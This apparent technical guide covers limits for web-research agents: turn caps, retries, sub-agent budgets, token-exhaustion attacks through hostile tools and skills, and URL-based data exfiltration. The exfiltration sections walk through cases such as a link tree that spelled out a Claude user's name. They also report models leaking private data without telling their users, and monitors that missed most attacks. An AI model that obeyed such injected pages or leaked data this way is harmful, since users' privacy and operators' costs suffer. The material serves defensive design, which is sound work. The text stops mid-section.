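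LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* documents a component that rejects any recursion limit below 25 and uses another setting or the default instead, on the grounds that a lower limit would break valid runs. A developer who asks for 10 may therefore get 25 or more. LangChain also changed the limit for its ready-made agent in *github langchain-ai/langchain langchain==1.2.14*, so the default of 25 may not apply to that agent.

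### What happens at the turn limit

An error at the turn limit can discard finished work. One user of OpenAI's kit complained in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* that the agent stopped in the middle of its tool calls and that neither its output nor the last tool result could be retrieved. The kit lets a developer supply a function that returns a prepared answer instead of the error. In the documentation's example, the user gets a message saying that the agent couldn't finish and asking for a narrower request.

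LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a better option for research tasks, in which a LangGraph program tracks how many steps remain and returns what it has before the error occurs. A web agent could use its last few steps to write up the pages it has read.

A developer can also save the agent's progress after each super-step. The reply to nirgi includes sample code that catches the error and resumes from the saved state with a limit of 200. This is convenient when a person decides the task deserves more work. But the resumed run presumably gets 200 steps on top of the first 50, and if the harness resumes automatically every time, the agent has no limit.

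Nested runs can have the same effect. In OpenAI's kit, an agent can hand the conversation to another agent, and the loop continues under the same turn limit. It can also call another agent as a tool, which starts a separate run that presumably counts its own turns. If every run has the default limit of ten turns, an agent that starts five nested runs in each of its first nine turns and answers in the tenth could start 45 runs, with up to 450 further turns in total.

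### Retries on top of retries

Several parts of a system may independently retry the same failed operation. Suppose a page always times out. The download library makes four attempts per request, as Crawlee does by default. The model reads the error and tries again, making three requests in all. The sub-agent then reports failure, and its parent starts two replacements, which repeat the process.

| Layer | Times it tries | Requests for the page so far |
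|---|---|---|
| Download library | 4 | 4 |
| Model | 3 | 12 |
| Parent agent | 3 | 36 |

Each layer's behavior is reasonable on its own, yet the site receives 36 requests for a page that never arrives. A cap in the download library wouldn't help, because the count restarts with each new call.

The cost of a retry also depends on which layer makes it. If the download library retries, the model doesn't need to run, so the operator pays for no extra tokens. If the model has to request the page again, the harness resends it the whole history, which might be 50,000 tokens. A replacement sub-agent also has to reread whatever its predecessor had read. It therefore makes sense to put most retries in the lowest layer and tell the model clearly when another attempt is pointless. Retrying may help after a timeout, but it won't help if the page doesn't exist.

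Calls to the model can fail too. An early version of LangChain's toolkit retried a failed model call up to six times by default, according to LangChain's *Dealing with API Errors*. The model can't see these retries and so can't include them in a budget, but the harness can if it counts each attempt rather than each completed call.

### Agents that start agents

Sub-agents are useful for web research because they can read different sources at the same time, and the parent receives their conclusions instead of every page. But their number grows quickly when they can start sub-agents of their own. If one agent starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents in total (1 + 5 + 25). A cap of 50 requests per agent would allow them 1,550 requests, while a shared cap of 50 would limit all 31 agents to 50 requests combined.

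| Levels below the first agent | Agents | Requests with 50 each | Requests with 50 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 300 | 50 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,550 | 50 |
| 3 | 156 | 7,800 | 50 |

A limit on nesting depth removes rows from this table but doesn't restrict how many agents start at each level. Bubble, a no-code app builder, has the same problem with ordinary workflows, which can schedule one another. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a limit on how many times in a row this may happen. With a limit of ten, one workflow can still schedule 1,000 others, because each has a depth of one. An agent harness needs to cap the total number of sub-agents as well as the number of levels. The total should include finished sub-agents, because otherwise an agent limited to five at a time could start five more every turn.

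A shared budget of 50 requests gives 31 agents an average of 1.6 each, which is hardly enough to do anything, so there is reason to start fewer agents. If agents draw on the budget as needed, the fastest sub-agent may also use it up before the others have begun.

Alternatively, each parent can give its children part of its own allowance. The first agent might keep 10 of its 50 requests and give 8 to each of its five children. Each child then keeps 3 and gives 1 to each of its own five. The total is 10 + (5 × 3) + (25 × 1) = 50. No agent can use up a sibling's requests, and the machines running the agents don't need to check a central counter for every request. However, some allowances go unused while other agents run short, so children should return whatever they don't need.

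The token budget should reserve some tokens for the first agent. If 30 sub-agents use all the tokens on reading, the first agent can't combine their findings into an answer. The sub-agents should also share a saved copy of each page they fetch. Five sub-agents with related questions will probably find some of the same search results, and sharing copies means the site has to serve each page only once.

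### A tool that keeps the agent calling

In all these examples the agent multiplies its work by accident, but *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately. The attack uses a hostile tool server that connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker changes the server's replies and the text that describes its tool to the model, so that the tool appears to need a long procedure in which the model writes a great deal at each step. The server returns the real result only at the end, so the agent still completes the user's task.

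Zhou and colleagues tested six models: Qwen-3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama-DeepSeek-70B, Mistral Large, Seed-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. They used 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two tool-use benchmarks. Their main measure of resource use was the number of tokens the model wrote for each query.

| Model and benchmark | Normal output | Output under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
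| Mistral Large, BFCL (largest increase) | 87 tokens | 57,255 tokens | 658-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ToolBench | 260 tokens | 81,830 tokens | 315-fold |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench (smallest increase) | 1,298 tokens | 85,037 tokens | 66-fold |

Mistral Large's 658-fold increase on BFCL is so high because its normal answers were very short. Under attack, it wrote fewer tokens there than in any other combination of model and benchmark. For an operator, the number of tokens written under attack matters more than the ratio, and it was between about 57,000 and 90,000 in every case.

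Most answers were still correct. Depending on the model and benchmark, 76% to 96% of attacked runs both followed the long procedure and achieved the user's goal. Without the attack, the models succeeded on 84% to 100% of the queries. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work running on the same machines.

An ordinary turn limit would probably not have prevented this. When Zhou and colleagues adapted an older attack for comparison, they gave it six tool calls to match their own attack, well within the ten-turn default of OpenAI's kit. Limiting the length of each response doesn't help much either, because their models already had a cap of 16,384 tokens per response, and six responses at that cap total more than 98,000 tokens.

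They also tested three kinds of defence:

- A filter measured how predictable the text of the query and the tool's reply was, since attack text often looks odd to a language model. This attack used ordinary English and scored well within the range of harmless tool descriptions.
- Monitors looked for suspicious behaviour. The model itself had to judge whether to abort, and two separate safety models read the whole record of the run. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, although they often caught the older attack.
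- Hard caps restricted the number of tokens or tool calls in a session. These bounded the cost, but the attack adapted and used as much of the allowance as it could.

The caps slow the abuse without detecting it, so Zhou and colleagues call them throttles. An operator may still be satisfied with a throttle. The study counts an attack as successful only if the answer is correct, and success rates remained high for most models even under tight caps. In those successful runs, the operator got the right answer and knew the maximum it could cost.

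### The same attack on a working assistant

*Beyond Max Tokens* used a simulator with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool, so its figures may not apply to real agents. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on their own installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and measured what it would cost at the model providers' prices. The attack came from a "skill", a package of instructions and code that a user can install to add a new task to the assistant.

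| Model | Ordinary request | Under the strongest attack | Increase in input tokens | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.02 | $0.29 | 16.4-fold | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.01 | $0.02 | 2.9-fold | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.19 | $1.01 | 5.1-fold | No |

The increases are much smaller than in the simulator, for at least two reasons. OpenClaw sends the model long instructions with every call, so even an ordinary request used between 13,000 and 61,000 input tokens. Also, DeepSeek soon wrote a short script to produce the long text instead of writing it directly, and Gemini did the same after writing some of it.

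However, the scripts didn't keep input small. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total under the main version of the attack, but its input rose from 13,337 tokens to 218,697 because the history went back to the model at every step. A cap on output would have missed nearly all of these tokens. About nine-tenths of Gemini's input came from the provider's cache, and cached input usually costs less, so the dollar amounts are upper bounds.

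An hourly task that wasted 80 cents per run would lose almost $20 a day. Dong and colleagues left scheduled tasks off during their tests to limit the expense, and they point out that such a task may show its user nothing while it runs. Someone watching a chat window might notice the attack, which in one Gemini run added nine model calls, six calls to the hostile tool and 56 seconds.

Both attacks require the user to connect a hostile tool or install a hostile skill, which a web page can't do by itself. But a website's operator could withhold an answer in much the same way, by splitting it across a series of pages and claiming on each that the rest is on the next. This would give the agent a plausible reason to continue, unlike a crawler trap full of nonsense.

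### Why the limit belongs in the harness

The simplest way to set a budget is to put it in the prompt: "Use no more than 50 requests, including those of your sub-agents." A capable model will probably respect this most of the time. The self-monitoring test in *Beyond Max Tokens* comes close to testing such instructions, though not directly, because the model had to notice that its own behaviour was wasteful and stop. It almost never did. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the attack presents each resource-intensive step as a necessary part of the task. A model with a budget in its prompt would have to choose between keeping to the budget and finishing the job, and the attacker writes some of the text it uses to decide. The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but an operator can't be sure of that.

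Even a model that follows instructions perfectly often lacks the information to stay within a request budget. Its context doesn't include retries made inside the download library. A sub-agent has no count of the requests made by other sub-agents, and an agent may lose its own count when the harness shortens a long history. The harness can keep all these counts in one place and add the remaining budget to the model's context.

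A setting that looks like a hard limit may not be one. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a turn cap in a program that runs coding agents from different companies. If the connection to an agent doesn't support the cap, the task runs without it. An operator should test each limit by setting it very low and checking that the agent stops. If the harness can't apply a spending limit, refusing the task would be safer.

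### A fixed allowance for each step

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed defence in *Bounded Autonomy*. Their system lets the agent decide how to do each part of a task, but not how many parts there are or how many resources each may use. A trusted program called the Host acts as the harness.

Before the agent starts, the Host loads a fixed graph of the task's steps. For a customer who wants to change a flight, the steps might be to find the booking, check the rules and make the change. Each step lists the tools the agent may use and the steps that must come before it. The agent can revise its plan within a step but can't add another step with its own budget. Changing its name or restarting doesn't give it a new budget either, so if it started 31 agents within one step, they would all share that step's budget.

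The agent also can't declare a step finished. The Host checks the outcome in the company's own records, for example by looking up whether the booking has changed, before unlocking the next step. A hostile tool can't pass this check by returning "completed". Between steps, the Host replaces the conversation with a short summary built by fixed rules, so a long piece of hostile text from one step doesn't stay in the agent's context for the rest of the task.

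Each step gets its token allowance once. The allowance has to be larger than the number of tokens the step will normally use, because the Host must be able to pay for the longest possible reply before it permits a call. Suppose a reply can have up to 16,000 tokens and a step needs two calls:

| Call | Input | Most it could cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 19,000 | 3,500 |
| Second | 4,000 | 20,000 | 4,500 |

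The step uses 8,000 tokens but needs an allowance of 23,500, because the first call used 3,500 and the second could use up to 20,000. Chen and colleagues calculate this requirement for each step in many runs without an attack. They take the largest requirement in each task, choose a level that covers 95% of the tasks, and adjust it by testing it on tasks they had held back. If Y is the resulting level and q is the most tokens the step's first call could use, the allowance is 1.02 × max(Y, q), which includes a 2% safety margin.

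The method treats a failed training task as if it had needed an infinite number of tokens, so it shouldn't be able to produce an allowance if more than about 5% of the training tasks fail. Yet in the later tests, agents completed only 45% to 50% of the banking tasks even without an attack. Chen and colleagues must have handled failed training tasks in some other way, but they don't explain how.

### The gateway and the recovery pool

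Every call to the model or a tool has to go through a gateway, because only the gateway holds the access keys. It reserves tokens from the step's allowance before each call and returns the unused ones afterwards, as in the method for page requests. It also checks each result before passing it to the agent.

Tool calls use no tokens until the model reads their results, so the gateway has separate limits for them. In the experiments, each task was limited to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. The gateway also uses fixed rules, not another model, to detect identical calls, repeated errors and long stretches without progress.

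When a step runs out of tokens or the gateway detects a problem, the Host freezes the step. The Host may then try to rescue it with tokens from a recovery pool, which is set aside at the start and never refilled. In the experiments, the pool held 10% of the task's total budget and allowed three rescue attempts for the whole task. The agent restarts with a clean history that the Host builds from facts it has checked, leaving out any results it had withheld as suspicious. If an earlier action, such as a payment, may have succeeded, the Host finds out whether it did before allowing a repeat.

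A task with a budget of 400,000 tokens shows how the accounts work together.

| Event | Spent | Held by steps | Not yet assigned | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | 0 | 360,000 | 40,000 |
| Step A receives 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Step A finishes after using 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 | 335,000 | 40,000 |
| Step B receives 60,000 | 25,000 | 60,000 | 275,000 | 40,000 |
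| A hostile tool wastes 40,000, and step B can't afford another call | 65,000 | 20,000 | 275,000 | 40,000 |
| A recovery attempt finishes step B for 15,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 295,000 | 25,000 |

Each row adds up to 400,000. The hostile tool can waste one step's allowance and then part of the recovery pool, but not the tokens that later steps need. With a single cap for the whole task, it could have used up the whole budget.

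### What Bounded Autonomy saved

Chen and colleagues tested the system with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of mainly customer service work for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. For comparison, they ran an agent with the same graph of steps but no token allowances, gateway or recovery pool.

Without an attack, the protection did not lower task completion and barely changed token use. With Qwen, the protected and unprotected agents both completed 76% of the tasks, and the protected agent used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek, the protected agent completed 86% of the tasks, compared with 83% for the unprotected agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

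Under attack, the savings depended heavily on the method. These are the results for Qwen at the strongest level of each attack, with average tokens per task:

| Attack | Tokens, unprotected | Tokens, protected | Saving | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points fewer |
| Repeated text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43% instead of 57% |
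| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48% instead of 43% |

The protected agent in the second row saved tokens by giving up on tasks, so it completed fewer of them. It used about 495,000 tokens per completed task, compared with 482,000 without protection. Some operators would accept this because they prefer an unfinished task to an unlimited bill, but it would also suit an attacker who wants to disrupt the service.

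The result for false timeouts is small because the attack produced at most four false errors per task, so it is weak evidence about an agent that retries for hours. The DeepSeek results were similar, with a saving of about 74% against a huge tool result and much smaller savings against the other attacks. The protected agent also failed some tasks at the highest levels.

The recovery pool raised the protected Qwen agent's task completion rate from 21–31% to 55–64%, averaged over all levels of each attack, and the agent used less than 40% of the tokens in the pool. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a budget, because a hard stop protects the operator's money but loses many tasks that a second attempt with a clean history could finish.

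The experiment doesn't show how much better the full system is than a simple cap, because the comparison agent had no token budget. The full system's largest saving was against an attack that inserted 512 kilobytes of repeated text into a tool result, roughly 130,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate for web pages. Cutting off long results, as Anthropic's fetch tool can, would probably have stopped most of that attack.

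The guarantee also depends on a secure Host and gateway, accurate token counts, and the agent having no other way to reach a model or tool. An agent that can run its own programs would need network restrictions as well. If these conditions hold, the total can't exceed the budget, even when the agent makes poor decisions.

Web research doesn't always fit the fixed graph. A company can list the steps for changing a flight and check its own records afterwards. Similarly, a harness could give a search for ten suppliers' prices one step and one allowance per supplier. It could then check that each price appears on a page from that supplier, but not that the page is correct. A task like "Collect everything about this company" has no list of steps and no record that shows when the work is complete. The harness can still give it an overall budget, a gateway that counts every call, and a small reserve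 for recovery that no retry or sub-agent can refill.

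## Leaking private data through the links an agent follows

A small request budget limits the operator's spending, but a few requests may be enough to leak private data to a hostile site. An agent often has access to its user's emails, files or past conversations, and every address it requests sends information to a server. Sending private data to an outsider is called exfiltration, and an agent needs only a page fetcher to do it.

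### What an address tells the server

The harness requests a page by sending its address to the site's server, which usually logs the address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the basic attack. A page uses prompt injection (text that the model takes as an instruction) to make the agent load an address on the attacker's site with private data added to the end. The attacker then reads the data from the log. The user may not notice, because agents often load addresses in the background, for example to display an image or preview a link.

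The obvious defence is to stop the agent from making up addresses. Anthropic's fetch tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so it refuses a new address with the user's name added to the end. Willison (2026) points out in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that this rule reliably blocks the basic attack. It works even if the page has fooled the model.

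An agent that follows only links already on a page can still leak private data, because the server sees which ones it chooses. Suppose an attacker writes a page that links to example.com/yes and example.com/no, and gets the agent to answer a question about its user by following one of them. The attacker learns the answer from the address the agent requests.

### How much one choice can carry

One bit of information is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A choice among n links carries at most log₂ n bits. With 36 links, one for each letter and digit, each choice carries at most about 5.2 bits, or one character. Five requests therefore carry at most five characters.

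| Links to choose from | Bits per request | Bits in five requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 23.8 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 25.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 49.8 |

A cap on requests is more useful here than a cap on links per page, because doubling the number of requests doubles the total data that can leak, while doubling the number of links on each page adds only one bit per request. But links can stand for whole names instead of letters, so a page with a link for each of 1,000 common surnames could reveal the user's surname in a single request.

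The number of bits is also a poor measure of the harm. One bit can reveal whether a user is pregnant. About 33 bits are enough, in principle, to single out one person among eight billion, and seven choices among 36 links carry more than that. An access key is much harder to steal this way. A random, case-sensitive key of 40 letters and digits holds about 238 bits and would take 47 requests. With a cap of ten requests, the attacker would get about a fifth of those bits and couldn't realistically guess the rest.

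### What a ban on repeat visits adds

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reported a leak of this kind to OpenAI in 2023, suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. In his Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he also suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that repeat visits during that time don't reach the server.

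With such a ban, the agent has 36 links to choose from at the first request, 35 at the second and 34 at the third. The total over five requests is log₂(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32), or 25.4 bits, slightly less than without the ban. The difference grows with the number of requests.

| Requests | Bits if repeats are allowed | Bits if repeats are banned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
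| 20 | 103.4 | 93.8 |
| 36 | 186.1 | 138.1 |
| 50 | 258.5 | 138.1 |

Once the agent has used all 36 links, it has none left to choose from, so the total can't go above about 138 bits. In practice, the ban may reduce leaks more than you would expect from these numbers, because it also rules out simple spelling, such as "Anna", which needs both A and N twice. An attacker would have to teach the model a more complicated code, which the model is more likely to get wrong.

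However, the ceiling depends on the number of links. Two links per character would raise it to about 345 bits, and a site that makes new links for every page has no ceiling.

### How Claude gave away its user's name

In July 2026, the developer Ayush Paul showed in *The Memory Heist* that such a site could get private data out of Claude, Anthropic's assistant (Paul, 2026). He attacked the ordinary chat app, which had two kinds of memory: a summary of the user's recent conversations, which the app updated daily and added to every new conversation, and a tool for searching the whole history. Claude could therefore have private data in its context whenever it read a web page.

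Paul first asked Claude to visit an address ending in his name, and the fetch tool refused. He then worked out that the tool allowed addresses in the user's message, addresses in search results, and any link on a page it had already fetched.

Following such links lets Claude browse a site, but it also lets the site's owner decide which addresses Claude may request. Paul built a home page with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and later added one for a hyphen. Each of those pages linked to pages with one more letter in the address, and the server generated them on request. When he asked Claude to spell his name, it requested /a, then /ay, then /ayu, and reached /ayush-paul on the tenth page. The rule allowed every request because each address was linked from the previous page.

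In that test, Paul had openly asked for his name. A real attacker would have to get the name using only the page's content, and Paul needed several attempts to do this. Simple injections worked unreliably, and an invented loyalty scheme made Claude suspicious. He succeeded with a coffee shop's website behind a fake Cloudflare bot check, which gave an AI assistant a plausible reason to identify its user. According to Willison, the site showed the fake check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person opening the same address in a browser wouldn't have seen it.

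Claude leaked Paul's full name, employer and hometown, and its answer showed no sign of this. *The Read-Only Lie*, on the blog אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם, adds that Paul had never told Claude his hometown, which Claude inferred from the name of a school hackathon. An agent can therefore leak more than its user knowingly told it.

According to the same post, the whole leak was roughly 30 characters long. With 27 links per page, that is about 143 bits in 30 requests. A ban on repeat visits would have made no difference, because every address was new. A cap of five fetches, including the home page, would have stopped Claude after it had leaked "ayus".

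Willison (2025) noticed this weakness long before the attack, when Anthropic released the developer version of the tool in September 2025. He had hoped the tool would accept only addresses from the user's own prompts, and was disappointed that it also accepted links from earlier fetches.

### A depth limit of zero

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally and paid him no bounty. Willison and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* both report that it then stopped the chat app's fetch tool from following links on the pages it fetches. If addresses from the user and search results count as seeds, this is a depth limit of 0.

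With a limit of 1, Claude couldn't have reached /ay, but it could still have spelled the name by visiting /a, /y, /u, /s and /h, which are all one link from the home page. Only a limit of 0 stops the agent from choosing among a page's links. Even then, a small leak is possible, because an attacker who owns several search results can see which one the agent opens. But getting 36 pages to appear for the same search is much harder than putting 36 links on a page.

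The developer version of the tool still follows nested links by default. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a recent Chinese edition of the tool's documentation, lists earlier fetch results among the sources the tool can take URLs from. A developer can now exclude those results with the "url_sources" setting, which gives the same depth limit as the chat app. The older English documentation didn't mention this setting, but warned of a "residual risk" of exfiltration and suggested capping requests, restricting the tool to a list of allowed sites or turning it off.

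The default settings also leave a much larger gap, because the tool accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools, even when those results repeat text that Claude wrote. If one of those tools runs code, Claude can use it to print an address it made up and then fetch that address. Addresses can be up to 250 characters long, so one fetch with 200 free characters could leak about as much data as 200 choices among 36 links. The "url_sources" setting can close this gap too, and any developer who gives Claude both private data and a code tool should use it.

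The tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or access key, unless the key was in the user's message or the developer's instructions. This helps against a key sent whole, but the tool can't recognize an address that carries only one letter of a key.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI instead tries to determine whether an address existed before the conversation. One of its crawlers records public addresses without access to any user's data. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has seen that exact address. If so, the page loads. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

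OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but found two problems with it. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can pass the check and still lead to an attacker's server. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

The index would make Paul's attack harder, because his server generated its pages on request and a crawler would normally not have seen them. But Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed addresses, and can use injected text to tell the model which character each one stands for. With thousands of addresses, each could stand for a whole word. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this trick in its paper on the method.

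Getting thousands of addresses into an index may not be difficult either. OpenAI's GPTBot fetched huge numbers of pages from Silvers's endless site, although the address index may depend on a more selective crawler. If an attacker could get 19,683 pages indexed, one for every three-character combination of letters and hyphens, five requests could carry 15 characters.

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes how the security company Radware made ChatGPT leak data one character at a time, using a prepared set of links for the letters and digits. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the links met stricter conditions, such as appearing in a public index.

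Rehberger still calls the index a significant improvement, but he worries more that some of OpenAI's developers won't use it. An earlier protection was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI now offers a Lockdown Mode for people who want more protection, which limits the outgoing requests an attack could use to send data.

One improvement would be for the agent to read the crawler's stored copy of a page instead of fetching the live one. The attacker's server would then receive no request, so the attacker would learn nothing from the agent's choice of page. The copy might be out of date, which matters much more for prices than for an encyclopedia article.

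### Splitting a secret across requests

If an agent can request any address, the basic attack needs only one request. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it works. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model far weaker than those in current products. It had a secret in its context, and the user always asked it to summarize a page. The researchers hid the attack in the page's title, description, main text or link text, and sent the agent there either directly or through redirects. In half the runs, the agent was told to send the secret in one piece, and in the other half, to send it as four fragments in separate requests.

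In 423 of the 480 runs (88%), the agent sent at least one request to the attacker's server. In 95% of those runs, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of it. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

Splitting the secret made each request look less suspicious. The first request contained sensitive data in 97% of the runs that asked for one piece, but in only 26% of the runs that asked for four. Lan and colleagues give a lower figure, 16%, for the first three requests taken together, which can't be right under their own definition because those three include the first. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, with requests reaching the attacker in 77% of runs instead of 99%. Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four pieces arrived.

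The researchers then tested defences against the one-piece attack, with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags that mark page text as untrusted | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in pages | 67% |
| Tags and instruction together | 57% |
| List of allowed sites | 0% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker's site, evil-collector.net, was obviously not on the list. Two filters that search addresses for suspicious data also stopped every leak, but fragments might get past them. One filter looks for random-looking text in values longer than ten characters, and each fragment had only four. The other looks for words such as "secret", which can be split between two fragments.

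A request cap makes such filters more useful. If a filter catches anything longer than ten characters and the cap is five requests, the agent can send at most 50 characters in the part of the address that the filter checks. That is still enough for many access keys, so preventing the agent from inventing addresses at all makes more sense. Lan and colleagues also recommend checking requests together instead of one at a time, and setting a rate limit for each session.

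The 88% figure comes from an experiment designed to favour the attacker, with a weak model and almost no safety instructions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found leaks in up to 100% of trials with a newer model that developers use directly, but none in 48 valid trials of the ChatGPT product. It couldn't determine which of the product's protections accounted for the difference.

### What limits add to a list of allowed sites

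A list of allowed sites is the strongest of these controls when the user knows in advance which sites the agent needs. It works because an attacker has to see the agent's requests as well as influence the agent, and someone who adds a hostile link to a Wikipedia article, for example, can't read Wikipedia's server logs.

Some allowed sites, however, reveal requests. An attacker could use a public visitor count, like the one at Vanderbilt University, in place of a log. *The Read-Only Lie* lists a case from June 2026 in which the channel was Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. The site was on the list of approved domains for Anthropic's coding agent until Anthropic removed it.

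Each control leaves different gaps, which is a good reason to combine them.

| Control used alone | Data written into a new address | Choice among 36 fixed links | Links that continue without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only addresses already in the conversation | Blocked | No effect | No effect |
| Only addresses in an independent index | Blocked | No effect if the links are indexed | Blocked unless the crawler has been there |
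| No repeat visits | No effect | At most 138 bits | No effect |
| Depth limit of 0 | No effect | Blocked for links on a page | Blocked |
| Cap of five requests | Five full addresses | 25.8 bits | 25.8 bits with 36 links per page |
| List without the attacker's site | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A request cap is the only control here that limits every kind of leak and works on any site, but it never reduces the leak to zero. The cap has to count failed requests, as Anthropic's tool does, because the server receives the address even if it replies with an error. The tool also now counts fetches across all the API requests in a turn, except some that Claude makes from code. But the count restarts with each new message or scheduled run, so an agent that runs hourly with a cap of five could leak about 620 bits a day to the same hostile page.

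The harness could also raise an alarm, as *The Read-Only Lie* suggests, when each address in a series of requests to one site is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's version, but an attacker can easily avoid it by using random strings of equal length as addresses, because the server can store which letter each link stands for.

### The research these limits break

A depth limit of 0 prevents ordinary browsing. An agent looking for a library's opening hours can read the home page but can't follow the link labelled "Branches". It also can't open the second page of a supplier's catalogue, move through a manual or follow a citation to its source. A new search sometimes finds the missing page, but search results often omit the later pages of a long list.

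*The Read-Only Lie* proposes a compromise in which the agent may follow links only on sites that the user names in that conversation. This adds one step for the user and works for the library and the supplier, but not for research where the agent has to find the sites itself. It also wouldn't protect a user who names a hostile site by mistake.

For open-ended research, removing the private data is probably better than removing the links. The harness can assign browsing to a sub-agent that receives only the question, without the user's memory, emails or files. That sub-agent can follow links to whatever depth the job needs, because it has little to leak. A second agent with access to the private data can then use the findings, with a depth limit of 0 or no web access.

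The question itself may still be private. A sub-agent that looks up a rare illness, or a company someone plans to buy, has to know what it is looking for, and a hostile page could extract that information one link at a time. The user should therefore leave out names and other details the search doesn't need, and a request cap still makes sense for the sub-agent.

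## Choosing the limits: what more pages add and what they risk

A browsing sub-agent with nothing private in its context can read many pages fairly safely, but someone still has to decide how many. The decision depends on coverage, which is the share of the wanted information contained in the pages read, and exposure, which is the chance that at least one of those pages is hostile. Coverage usually rises quickly at first and then slows down, while exposure and cost keep growing roughly steadily, so at some point the next page isn't worth reading.

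### How far people go into a site

Baeza-Yates and Castillo asked how many levels a search engine's crawler must cover to collect the pages that people visit. Their three models all assume a visitor who goes one level deeper with probability q after each page, but differ in what the visitor does when not going deeper.

| Model | What the visitor does with probability 1 − q | Share of page views within k clicks |
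|---|---|---|
| A | Goes back one level | 1 − (q/(1 − q))ᵏ⁺¹ |
| B | Leaves the site or returns to the first page | 1 − qᵏ⁺¹ |
| C | Goes to any level seen so far, chosen at random | 1 − (2 + k − (k + 1)q)qᵏ⁺¹ |

Model B is the easiest to follow. At every level, a share q of visitors go one level deeper and the rest return to the first page, with a new visit counted as a return. The first page therefore gets a share 1 − q of all page views, and each level below it gets q times as many views as the level above. If q is 0.5, the first page gets half of all views, the next level a quarter, and so on. The first page and the three levels below it together get 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of all views.

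In model A, if q is 0.5 or more, the visitor drifts deeper forever, and no depth limit covers any fixed share of the views. For smaller values of q, model A gives the same curve as model B with a different q, so Baeza-Yates and Castillo compared only B and C with real data.

The data came from server logs of about 186,000 visits to 13 websites in Chile, Spain, Italy and the United States, excluding known bots. Model B was the best fit for ten of the sites, with q between 0.51 and 0.72. On most sites, more than 90% of page views were within three or four clicks of the page where the visit began. The two blogs needed six or seven clicks, probably because posts were short and people read about ten pages per visit instead of two or three.

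As a check, Baeza-Yates and Castillo crawled about three million pages of the Chilean web. The first five levels of the sites held more than 80% of total PageRank, the link-based score that Najork and Wiener used.

### Why visits are a rough guide for an agent

These results suggest a depth limit of three to five for a general crawl, but an agent may need a page that almost nobody reads, such as an old product recall. A limit that covers 90% of page views could miss that page every time.

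A small group of visitors is also more persistent than the average. On the sites other than blogs, visitors on the first page went deeper 46% of the time, but those who had reached level 15 went deeper 76% of the time. Visitors that far down probably have a specific purpose, as an agent does.

The study measures depth from the page where the visit began, which often wasn't the home page. On one reference site, only 11% of visits started at the home page. The result therefore applies better to an agent that arrives from a search engine than to one that starts at the home page and works down.

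Finally, three levels can hold a handful of pages or thousands, so the study is a guide to where to look but doesn't help much in deciding how many pages to read. Search engine researchers have long limited both depth and page count. The crawler in *Crawling a Country* (Baeza-Yates, Castillo and colleagues, 2005) stopped at depth 5 for pages that a server generates on request and depth 15 for stored files, and took at most 25,000 pages from any site.

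### What more searches add

Experiments with research agents are more useful for choosing the number of pages. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent a search tool and a page reader, with a separate cap on each. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching. Without tools, the model answered 6.3% correctly.

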